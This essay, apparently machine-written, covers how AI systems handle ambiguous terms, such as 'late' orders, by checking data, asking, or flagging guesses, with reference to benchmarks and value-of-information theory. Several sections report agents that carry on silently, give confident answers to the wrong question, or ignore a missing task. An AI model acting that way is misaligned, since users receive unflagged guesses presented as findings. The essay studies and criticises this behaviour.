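# Should an AI test its guesses against available data before asserting them?

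## Ambiguous terms, available data and the choices open to an AI

People often ask AI systems questions using words that could mean more than one thing. The system may have access to a table, a file or the output of a program that would show which meaning fits. It can check that data before it answers, ask the person, or guess, with or without saying that it guessed. Most research on this choice concerns systems that query databases, write code or search the web. A wrong guess in such work is hard to spot because the resulting number looks just like a correct one.

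In an invented example, a user gives an AI system a folder with a table of 1,000 orders from 2023 and asks how many were "late". The table supports three different counts.

| Reading | What "late" means | Late orders |
|---|---|---|
| A | shipped after the required date | 120 |
| B | delivered after the promised date | 180 |
| C | the status field contains LATE | 95 |

An old report in the same folder gives the share of late orders as 12% but doesn't define "late". A *reading* is one possible meaning of an ambiguous term or request, and "late" has three here. *Available data* means whatever the system can inspect during the task, in this case the table and the old report. All three counts are arithmetically correct. Reading A mostly measures the warehouse, B measures the warehouse and the carrier together, and C measures whatever led a person or program to fill in the status field. Reading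 A would badly mislead a manager who wants to know whether to change carriers.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, which turn plain-language questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language, offers a definition that fits this case. It counts a question as ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent queries answer it correctly, given the database and any background knowledge that comes with it. Two queries are non-equivalent if their results would differ for some possible state of the database. Ambiguity therefore depends on the database and background knowledge as well as the wording. Removing the delivery dates and the status field from the table would leave "late" with one reading, and so would adding a company glossary that defines the word. Extra documents can also add ambiguity, and *ABISS* has a separate category for background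 knowledge that contains two incompatible definitions of the same concept.

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), a paper on questions about tabular data, argues that people leave gaps partly because they rely on the system to do some of the work, and so shouldn't be blamed for them. The person asking about late orders may never have seen the column names, and may reasonably expect the system to work out which ones to use.

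### Four responses

The system can commit silently. To *commit* is to give a final answer or act based on one reading, and *silent commitment* means doing so without telling the user that other readings were possible. For example, the system might reply only "120 orders were late".

The system can check first. A *check* is an action that yields evidence about which reading or claim is right, such as a query or a short program. The system might compute all three counts, look for the rule that fills the status field, and open the old report. To do this it has to work as an *agent*, a language model that proceeds in steps. The model writes a request to run a tool (a *tool call*), other software runs the tool, and the model reads the result as text before taking the next step.

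It can put a *clarifying question* to the user: does "late" refer to shipping or to delivery?

Or it can give a *flagged guess*, which means answering while stating the assumption behind the answer and saying that the assumption is unchecked. For example, it might say, "120, if 'late' means shipped after the required date. I haven't checked whether your company uses the word that way."

When a question lacks a detail, AI agents usually seem to carry on without asking or stating an assumption, at least in deep research, where an agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took complete research questions, removed or blurred details such as the time period or a technical term, and recorded whether agents asked, stated an assumption, or carried on with no sign of having noticed the gap. The agents showed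 no sign of noticing in 46.7% to 97.4% of runs, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the missing detail, and asked in at most 18.1%. The three agents were two fairly small open models and GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the strongest models, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer systems.

An AI can combine these responses. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL method that writes a query for each reading and runs them all. If two readings return the same result, it drops one as a duplicate. If the results differ, it asks the user about the difference. In the late-orders example, the user would learn that the answer is 120, 180 or 95 depending on the definition, which would make the question much easier to answer than a bare "what do you mean by late?" A system can also check the data and then flag what is still uncertain, for example by answering "120 by shipping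 date, which matches the 12% in your old report; 180 if you count by delivery date." I expect many users would prefer that to any of the four responses on its own.

### Uncertainty about the data and uncertainty about intent

Suppose the user had asked only about customers in California. The system would need to know whether the table stores the state as "California" or "CA", which it could find out with one query. That query would not show what the user means by "late", though the two questions are easy to confuse.

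*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives a very similar worked example. Its agent can run up to five small exploratory queries before it writes its final SQL. The question concerns California orders that shipped late in 2023. The agent's first query lists some of the states in the customer table, including "CA". Its second fetches the shipping date and the required date from three orders. From these, the agent concludes that "late" means shipped after the required date. That may well be right, but the definition came from the model, and the query did not test it. The rows show only how the table formats dates and that an order can ship after its required date.

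Tian and Zhang's error counts support this. In failed tasks on BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, 41.3% of the errors came from misreading the database, 24.8% from misreading the question, and the rest from writing the SQL. Exploratory queries, together with a rule-based checklist for the final SQL, cut the database errors by 42% but the question errors by only 6%. Tian and Zhang attribute the smaller reduction to ambiguity in the language itself. These figures are estimates, because GPT-4o classified the errors, with 88% accuracy on the 100 cases they checked by hand, but the gap between the two reductions is large.

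*AmbiSQL* (2025) gives another example of the first kind, where a user writes "New York City" but the database contains "NYC". *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) has an example of the second kind, a request to find "elderly people" with no age given. A column of birth dates can show how many people are over 65 or over 80, but not which age the user meant.

The same split appears in robotics. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a camera can list the medicines on a table but cannot determine which one a person wants for reasons they have not given. Asking the person, in turn, cannot reveal an object that the robot has not yet seen. Likewise, someone who does not know that the order table has a status field cannot choose or reject reading C until the system has looked.

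In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them the missing information was a fact about the world, such as a ticket number or a booking rule, and in 10.9% it was something only the user could supply. In one example, a passenger asks for a "later" flight. An agent that only asks questions requests a ticket number it could have looked up, while one that only looks things up will book the wrong flight.

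Their method for telling the two apart has some simple mathematics behind it. The model proposes $K$ readings of the user's goal, and for each reading $k$ it estimates a probability distribution $p_k$ over its possible next actions. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one action is certain. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

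The term in brackets measures disagreement between readings. If it exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. The last term measures the doubt that remains once a reading is fixed. If that exceeds 0.20, the agent checks the available data. Otherwise it acts. Asking comes first because the right check may depend on what the user wants.

When a small model, Qwen3-8B, did the tasks, the combined method succeeded in 28.17% of them on average. A version that could only ask succeeded in 25.15%, one that could only check in 22.85%, and the plain agent in 17.40%. On the shop tasks, checking alone did slightly worse than the plain agent (15.7% against 16.8%), so looking things up did not help by itself when the goal was unclear.

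In the late-orders example, if each of the three readings leads with certainty to its own query, the last term is zero and the bracket is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. Under the rule, the agent then asks the user without opening the old report. This is a gap in the method, because data can settle what a word means when they record how the user or the organisation uses it. Companies keep many such records, including glossaries, saved queries and the code that sets a status field.

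The old report is a weak record of that sort, and probability can express how weak. A *prior* is the probability given to a reading before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Suppose the system starts with one third for each reading, and that a figure of 12% would appear in the report with probability 0.8 if the company counts by reading A and 0.1 if it counts by B or by C (these numbers are invented too). Multiplying each prior by its matching probability and rescaling the results to add up to one gives posteriors of 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. Reading A is now the best guess by a wide margin, but it still has a one in five chance of being wrong. Even a perfect record of company usage would leave some doubt, because a user who is investigating the carrier wants B this time, whatever the old report counted.

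Technical papers use other names for this distinction. Statisticians divide uncertainty into *aleatoric*, meaning noise that more knowledge cannot remove, and *epistemic*, meaning lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) links aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity in a request, which calls for clarification, and epistemic uncertainty to doubt about a fact, which calls for looking it up or deferring. But a user's unstated meaning doesn't fit the definition of aleatoric uncertainty well, because one short reply can clear it up. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, therefore treats what the user left out as a separate source of uncertainty, called *underspecification uncertainty*. The plainer words "data" and "intent" are enough here.

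### The case for testing and the case for a flagged guess

The argument for testing is that it replaces a guess with evidence, often with little extra effort. When Tian and Zhang switched off the exploratory queries, accuracy on BIRD fell from 65.12% to 62.13%. The queries and the extra reasoning around them had raised the average time per question from 1.0 to 3.4 seconds. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a check can improve the final result, but few people would object to waiting two more seconds for a figure in a board report. Skipping the check can waste the user's time. *ConDABench* (2025), an evaluation of language models on data analysis, describes the typical failure as a confident answer to the wrong question, such as a growth rate for the wrong quantity or period. The user then has to discover the error and start again. Anthropic has also counted unverified guesses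 outside benchmarks, in real sessions with its models.

A flagged guess, however, takes little time or effort, and the AI doesn't claim evidence it lacks. A user who wanted delivery dates can read "shipped after the required date" and correct the system in one line. Developers' stated aims allow for this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new guidance covers what a model is uncertain about.

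Flagging a guess does not improve it, however. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, agents that stated an assumption lost more answer quality than agents that noticed nothing. Two things weaken this evidence against flagging. Agents probably state assumptions on the harder questions, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The score also measured only how well the report answered the original, complete question, so a warning that would have let the user correct the assumption did not raise it.

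A flag's usefulness also depends on how well the system judges its own uncertainty. A system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 80% confidence in a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents tend to be overconfident. An overconfident system will leave out the flag just when the user needs it.

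Asking the user every time creates other problems. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous general-knowledge questions for a simulated user. Telling the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.90 turns to 4.20, the model repeated itself far more often, and accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%.

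Training affects which of these responses a model tends to give. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the expected answer is 120 and the score depends only on the final number. A model that guesses 120 without saying it is a guess then gets the same score as one that reached 120 by checking, and adding "I have not checked" does not raise the score.

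## Noticing that a term has more than one meaning

Suppose a system reads "how many orders were late?" and immediately writes a query that counts orders shipped after the required date. The query runs and returns 120. Nothing prompts the system to check what "late" means, because a database returns no error for a well-formed query, even if it counts the wrong orders.

Probability theory gives the same result. A system that never considers delivery dates or the status field has in effect given those readings a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. It would then treat the 12% in the old report as confirmation of 120, and no other document in the folder could change its conclusion.

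### Recognising ambiguity on request

Many models can identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models also raise the ambiguity when asked only to answer. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Separately, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

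| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

No model asked for clarification in more than 4.9% of its answers to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity and don't show it, but the third column weakens the claim that they know. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its label carried hardly any information. Some of the apparent knowledge is just a readiness to say "ambiguous" once somebody raises the possibility. The low rates of asking are stronger evidence that models don't show what they know, although the scheme had no category for a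 model that answered and named its assumption, so some of those answers were probably counted as plain answers. All ten models are also well behind current ones.

Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages along with the questions. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Recognition of ambiguous questions fell in six of the ten models, including GPT-4o, where it dropped from 80.3% to 62.4%, and rose in the other four. Su and Cardie suspect that models take a supporting passage as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, giving a system a table that could show which meaning of "late" is right may also make it less likely to notice that the word has more than one meaning.

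Newer agents also follow such cues. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took agents partway through tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their past actions and current surroundings, and the instructions allowed them to ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol still took another action in 94.6% of its responses in an online shop, 81.3% in a household and 36.7% in a science laboratory. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the recent steps suggested an obvious next move and 28.9% when a choice was still open. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing but continued anyway. One vague word in an otherwise clear request presumably gives an agent even less reason to stop.

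### Agents that carry on

An agent with tools can do damage before anyone notices that it chose the wrong meaning. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is complete, and the other differs by a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and stops on the second, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

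Two of the eight kinds of change are directly relevant to whether a model notices an unclear request. When the change removed a necessary detail, the 17 models each passed between 34.2% and 69.4% of pairs. When it made the requested action ambiguous, they passed between 19.2% and 53.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, but passed only a third of the pairs with an ambiguous action. Each kind of change has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model ran each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

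In other AgentAbstain tasks, the problem appears only after the agent has looked something up. In one, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the file's metadata give the year as 2024 and the official registry gives 2025. In 74% of the failed runs across such tasks, the agent had already received the tool result that should have made it stop. AgentAbstain calls this mostly a failure of compliance rather than awareness. That interpretation is generous, because a model can receive contradictory information without detecting the contradiction.

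A sentence in the system prompt can make agents stop more often, but this is different from making them better at telling when to stop. AgentAbstain separates the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here a hit is stopping when the agent should stop, a false alarm is stopping when it should act, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a model stops more often in both cases, its $d'$ can stay the same. With a strict instruction never to guess missing details, Claude Opus 4.7 handled 92.9% of the "stop" tasks correctly, up from 79.0%, but its success on the "act" tasks fell from 76.1% to 56.4%. Its $d'$ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had rarely stopped before, $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 and the share of pairs it passed rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. The instruction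 is therefore worth trying on a model that acts too readily. However, the people who wrote the instruction knew which kinds of problem the benchmark contained, and an ordinary developer wouldn't know that about their own tasks.

Wen and colleagues sorted their deep-research agents' responses into Ask, Assume (the agent states an assumption and goes on) and Unaware. GPT-5.4 mini did the sorting, and it agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192. These are the shares on ResearchQA, one of their three benchmarks, after they had removed or blurred all the important details of each question:

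| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs when the question was fully stripped, but in only 1.7% when just the scope was missing, such as the period or the population. It seems to detect a single gap far less readily than a question with almost nothing left in it, and a single gap is probably more common. Results also depend on the benchmark. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51.0% of runs with fully stripped questions.

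One of the original questions asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Yet across the experiments, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. For DR Tulu, it was about half whether the questions were complete or fully stripped, so a user could not tell from checking the citations that a report was about the wrong subject.

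### One word, two opposite results

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows how much a single word can matter. In the study, 150 AI coding agents received the same six questions and the same data, which covered every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own container so that none could read another's work.

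One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Nearly all the disagreement among the agents came from how they interpreted "volume". Ninety measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both results can be true, because SPY's price roughly doubled over the period. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 10.69 percentage points across all agents, but 0.25 among those that chose dollars and 0.11 among those that chose shares.

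Gao and Xiao never gave the agents a reworded version of that question, so the study offers only indirect evidence of how much precise wording helps. One question asked about the quoted spread, a trading cost, and defined it as the difference between the best ask and the best bid price. All 150 agents found that it fell, and their estimates had an interquartile range of 0.43. The question about the realized spread also explained its term but did not specify whether large trades should count for more than small ones, and the interquartile range was 5.28. A definition prevents disagreement only about the choices it specifies, so "shipped after the required date" would still leave open whether cancelled orders count as late.

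These agents had instructions to propose a measure and give its formula, so a reader of any one report could see whether it used dollars or shares. But the reader would not learn that the other measure reverses the answer. An agent can state its definition without taking the harder step of noticing that the term has another.

Review by other models didn't narrow the range for volume, which stayed at 10.69 after each agent received written comments from two AI reviewers and revised its work. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, two of which measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had chosen dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had chosen shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied whichever report caught their attention without asking which measure suited the question.

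### Measuring disagreement between samples

Disagreement between runs can itself serve as a detector. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested a method called *semantic entropy*, which samples several outputs from a model, groups the equivalent ones and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If a share $p_i$ of the samples falls into group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

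Suppose a system writes ten separate queries for the late-orders question. Six return 120, three return 180 and one returns 95. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 .$$

The maximum for three groups is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. A developer might set a threshold of 0.5, above which the system must investigate before answering. The 90–60 split over "volume" gives 0.67, which is close to the two-group maximum of 0.69 and well above the threshold.

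Entropy can also be high when the question is unambiguous, because the ten queries might differ only through the model's mistakes in its SQL. Zhang and Choi's own method, INTENT-SIM, therefore simulates the clarifications a user might give and measures the entropy of those instead of the outputs. This captures differences in meaning more directly, although the clarifications still come from the model rather than from real users.

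Low entropy is more dangerous, because every sample can share the same default reading. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao also gave the volume question to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 counted shares. The interquartile range dropped to 1.7, and the entropy of the split was only 0.13. The question was just as ambiguous, but an entropy threshold of 0.5 would have flagged it for the Claude agents and let it through for the Codex agents. If each run has a 34 in 35 chance of choosing shares, ten runs will all agree about three times out of four, giving an entropy of zero.

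Drawing more samples reveals a second meaning only if the model sometimes uses it. All fifty Opus agents in the market study measured market efficiency with a variance ratio, while 87 of the hundred Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. Someone who sampled only Opus would have seen no disagreement. Mixing models from different families or developers helps somewhat, but all 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a linear trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study with the same design used changes from one period to the next. This comparison is rough because the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend line, and most of the human teams' questions were different.

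Some researchers accept that the measurement depends on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes an earlier method, APA, that defines perceived ambiguity as a property of a particular model. APA has the model rewrite the question more clearly, then measures how much the model's entropy over the next words drops. A model that was already certain of its default reading would show little or no drop.

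*CLAIM* (2026) adds a second signal. One part of the system applies a threshold to the entropy of sampled answers, another judges from the wording whether the question is complete, and a third model decides when they disagree. This can catch an ambiguous term even when every sample assumes the same meaning, because the second judgement doesn't depend on the samples. But Su and Cardie's figures suggest that such judgements also flag many clear questions, so the results depend heavily on the third model.

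### Searching for a rival reading

A system can also find other readings by prompting a second model to disagree with the first. *Probing Ambiguity* does this in its text-to-SQL method, which runs a query for each reading and asks the user about any difference. An "anchor" agent gives the most likely reading and its confidence that no other is reasonable. An "adversary" agent then looks for a different reading, given a list of those it may not repeat. The list starts with the anchor's reading, and each new one is added until the adversary finds no more or the list reaches five.

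In its worked example, a user asks for "$150 wellness programs and day spas". The anchor applies the price to both, while the adversary applies it only to the wellness programs and includes every day spa. The anchor's query returns two rows and the adversary's returns six, so the system has evidence that the difference matters.

On AMBROSIA, a benchmark of 440 questions of which 131 are ambiguous, the method found every listed reading for 75.8% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the roles. The same model reached 59.0% when the prompt only asked it to write several interpretations. Giving a model one definite reading to contradict seems to work better than asking it for several, though the method's prompts also included examples of AMBROSIA's three types of ambiguity. A model trained on the benchmark did better, at 82.3%, when it could see the whole database. When the models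 saw only the names and structure of the tables, the adversarial method scored 70.1% and the trained model 66.4%.

The search can still miss readings. If the anchor is at least 95% confident that its reading is the only one, the adversary never runs, so an overconfident anchor prevents the check when it is needed. The adversary may also have no more information than the anchor about how a company uses a word. It can also produce spurious readings. For 33.0% of the questions, the method returned more distinct results than the benchmark lists.

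Running the queries removes some of the excess interpretations, but it can also hide a real ambiguity. If every parcel shipped on time last month also arrived on time, and every parcel shipped late arrived late, the shipping and delivery readings of "late" give the same count, so the method drops one. This is harmless for a single answer, but it is a mistake if the user saves the query for a monthly report, because the counts will differ as soon as the carrier is late delivering parcels that shipped on time.

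A more direct approach is to have the model list the possible choices before it answers. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool that does this before it writes any analysis code. For each ambiguous phrase, the model explains why the phrase matters and offers two interpretations for the user to choose from. In a test of a simpler version, six models ran ten times each and could report up to three ambiguities per run. They reported 172 out of a possible 180. A model told to look for ambiguities will nearly always report some, so their validity needs a separate check.

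Gao and Xiao include such a judgement in the system they built after the market study. One agent lists the analytical choices in a published study and must tie every option to a named variable or file. A second agent judges whether each option is valid. For ten published studies, the first agent listed 1,857 options, and the second rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

Drawing a term's possible meanings from the data helps when repeated samples share the same default. A model that defaults to shipping dates may never produce the status-field reading of "late", however many times it is sampled, but it will come across the field if it has to go through the columns one by one. An option that no agent proposes still goes uncounted, as Gao and Xiao acknowledge, and checking the data won't reveal a meaning that left no trace in the files. Their full assessment cost a median of $56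 per paper, far too much to spend on a question about late orders, but reading the column names takes a single query.

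## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

Once a system has identified three readings of "late", it has to decide whether to look for evidence before it answers. Opening the old report takes one step, while searching the company's code for the rule that fills the status field could take many. The *value of information* of a check is how much the final result is expected to improve if the system makes the check before committing. A check is worth making if that improvement outweighs the time, money and effort it takes.

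### When evidence is free

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

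The late-orders example shows how the proof works, with a new set of invented numbers. The system starts with priors of 0.5 for reading A (shipped late), 0.3 for B (delivered late) and 0.2 for C (the status field). It expects the figure in the old report to match the user's reading with probability 0.9, and to match each of the other two with probability 0.05. Multiplying the priors by these numbers gives the probability of every combination:

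| User's reading | Report gives 12% (A) | Report gives 18% (B) | Report gives 9.5% (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.270 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.20 |

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A system that answers without opening the report must pick one row, and the best row is right half the time. A system that opens the report first can pick the best cell in each column, which raises its probability of being right to 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.90. If the report gives 12%, the posterior probability of A is 0.450 / 0.475, or about 0.95.

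Good's proof generalises this comparison. Let $f(j,k)$ be the contribution to expected utility from choosing answer $j$ when the check gives result $k$. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because the best cell in each column is at least as large as the cell in any fixed row.

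The two sides are equal when the same answer is best whatever the check shows. If the prior for A were above 0.9 and B and C shared the rest equally, no figure in the old report would change the answer, so opening it would gain nothing by this measure. Opening the report might still let the system drop a warning from its reply, but a score of 1 or 0 doesn't count that benefit.

Good also applied the result to records a person already holds. He argued that consulting a record is itself an observation, so it is worth doing as long as the effort is negligible. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI system with a folder of company files.

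Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to put a price on information in "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He reasoned that a company should pay a perfect clairvoyant the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it.

In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would raise that to 28/96, while knowing the rival's bid would raise it to 54/96. The second uncertainty is only twice as wide as the first, but removing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company could then control whether it wins the contract. Whether a system should investigate something therefore depends much more on how much the answer could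 improve its decision than on how uncertain the answer is.

No real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. In the late-orders example, that answer would raise the chance of being right from 0.5 to 1. The old report raises it to 0.9, so a longer search through the company's code could add at most 0.1.

### When checks cost something and can mislead

One way to account for the delay and expense of a check is a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, which is the share of its value that an answer keeps after one check. Opening the old report is worthwhile if $0.9\gamma > 0.5$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.56. Guessing is therefore better only if the check removes more than about 44% of the answer's value. Few answers about late orders lose that much in the 2.4 seconds that Tian and Zhang's exploratory queries added.

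The threshold depends on how good the evidence is. If the report's figure matched the user's reading with probability 0.6 and each of the other readings with probability 0.2, opening the report would be worthwhile only for $\gamma$ above 0.83.

Good's guarantee holds relative to the reasoner's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the folder mixes reports from several departments, so the figure matches this user's reading only 40% of the time. A system that still assumes a 90% match rate will follow the report and be right 40% of the time, while its first guess would have been right 50% of the time. The check makes its answer less likely to be right, even though it took no time or effort.

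The proof also requires that the reasoner update its probabilities correctly and that looking not change the facts the decision depends on. An agent can easily change those facts, for example by running a test program that overwrites the table it is supposed to inspect. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion false and examines what the proof assumes.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often using a tool made models' answers worse. Seven models did the same tasks without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. In one task, the models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the descriptions whose factual accuracy had been low or middling without it, and worsened 32% of those that had already scored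 high. Some of that drop is probably noise in the scoring, because a description near the top of the scale has little room to move except down.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. Choosing the better result for each entity in hindsight, with or without a search, would have scored 0.94 and required searches for 39%. The model searched nearly as often as this hindsight policy, but apparently for many of the wrong entities. No real system could reach 0.94, though, because the hindsight policy also benefits from luck in individual answers.

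An agent cannot compare the results of making and skipping a tool call during ordinary work, because a single run shows only one of them (*ToolGate*, 2026). It has to estimate the value of a check from past cases or from its own confidence.

### Giving the model the probabilities

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, would weigh cost against uncertainty if it had usable estimates of both. They estimated the relevant probabilities outside the agent's own reasoning and put them in the prompt with the discount factors. The model then decided at each step whether to explore further or commit.

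They began with a version of Pandora's Box, a search problem from economics. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows the prior probability that each box holds it. The agent can either commit to a box, which ends the game, or verify one, which shows for certain whether the prize is there but multiplies the final reward by $\gamma$.

Their short rule is to commit when the top posterior exceeds $\gamma$ and otherwise to verify the likeliest box. The first half is always right, because even a check that led to certain success would be worth only $\gamma$. The second half is exact for two boxes but can fail for three or more. The full policy in their appendix compares the two options directly:

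$$V(S) = \max\big\{\,q,\;\; \gamma\,[\,q + (1-q)\,V(S \setminus i^*)\,]\,\big\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of remaining boxes, $i^*$ is the most likely one, $q$ is its posterior, and $V$ is 1 when one box remains. With the late-orders priors and $\gamma = 0.6$, the agent should check under the short rule, since 0.5 is below 0.6. But verifying A is worth only 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, less than the 0.50 from committing to A at once. If the check on A failed, the agent would still not know whether the answer was B or C.

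In 100 games with three boxes, Qwen3-8B matched the optimal policy 94% of the time when it had the priors and 23% of the time when it didn't. That gap exaggerates the improvement in reasoning, because nobody can reliably find the best move without knowing the priors. A better comparison is with the 20% it scored when it had the priors but its step-by-step thinking was switched off, which shows that it needed both.

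The other two tasks were closer to real work. In the retrieval task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and could fetch a passage before answering. The discount for fetching, $\gamma$, varied from 0.10 to 0.65. If $p_{\text{direct}}$ is the chance of being right from memory and $p_{\text{ret}}$ the chance after retrieval, the model should retrieve when $\gamma\, p_{\text{ret}} \ge p_{\text{direct}}$, the same comparison as in the late-orders example. The model's stated confidence was a very poor estimate of $p_{\text{direct}}$, with an average gap of 0.618 between confidence and accuracy. Ding and colleagues rescaled the confidence using questions with known answers, which cut the gap to 0.029.

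In the file-format task, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip the first row. A test revealed one of these facts with certainty. Running the code could also expose a wrong guess. Both actions reduced the reward. File names contained hints, such as "_eu" or "_tsv", and a tiny separate model turned them into probabilities. Its top guess was right 67% of the time.

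| Task | Method | Accuracy | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Never retrieve | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Retrieval | Always retrieve | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Retrieval | Model decides | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Retrieval | Model decides, with probabilities | 51.2% | 0.293 |
| File format | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| File format | Reinforcement learning, with probabilities | 99.1% | 0.268 |

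The probabilities raised the reward by only 0.010 in the first task and 0.009 in the second, but they had a clearer effect on behaviour in the file-format task. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to test before running any code, however small the penalty for running code was. The model trained with the probabilities sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often as the penalty increased.

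That flexibility helped only in some conditions. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was statistically significant when running code cost half as much as a test or the same amount. When code cost twice as much as a test, the model with the probabilities still did significantly better than a fixed policy of testing first. At four times the cost, the two did about equally well, so a fixed policy can be good enough at some cost ratios. Misleading probabilities were worse than none, with the reward falling to 0.203 when Ding and colleagues put 95% on the wrong format options.

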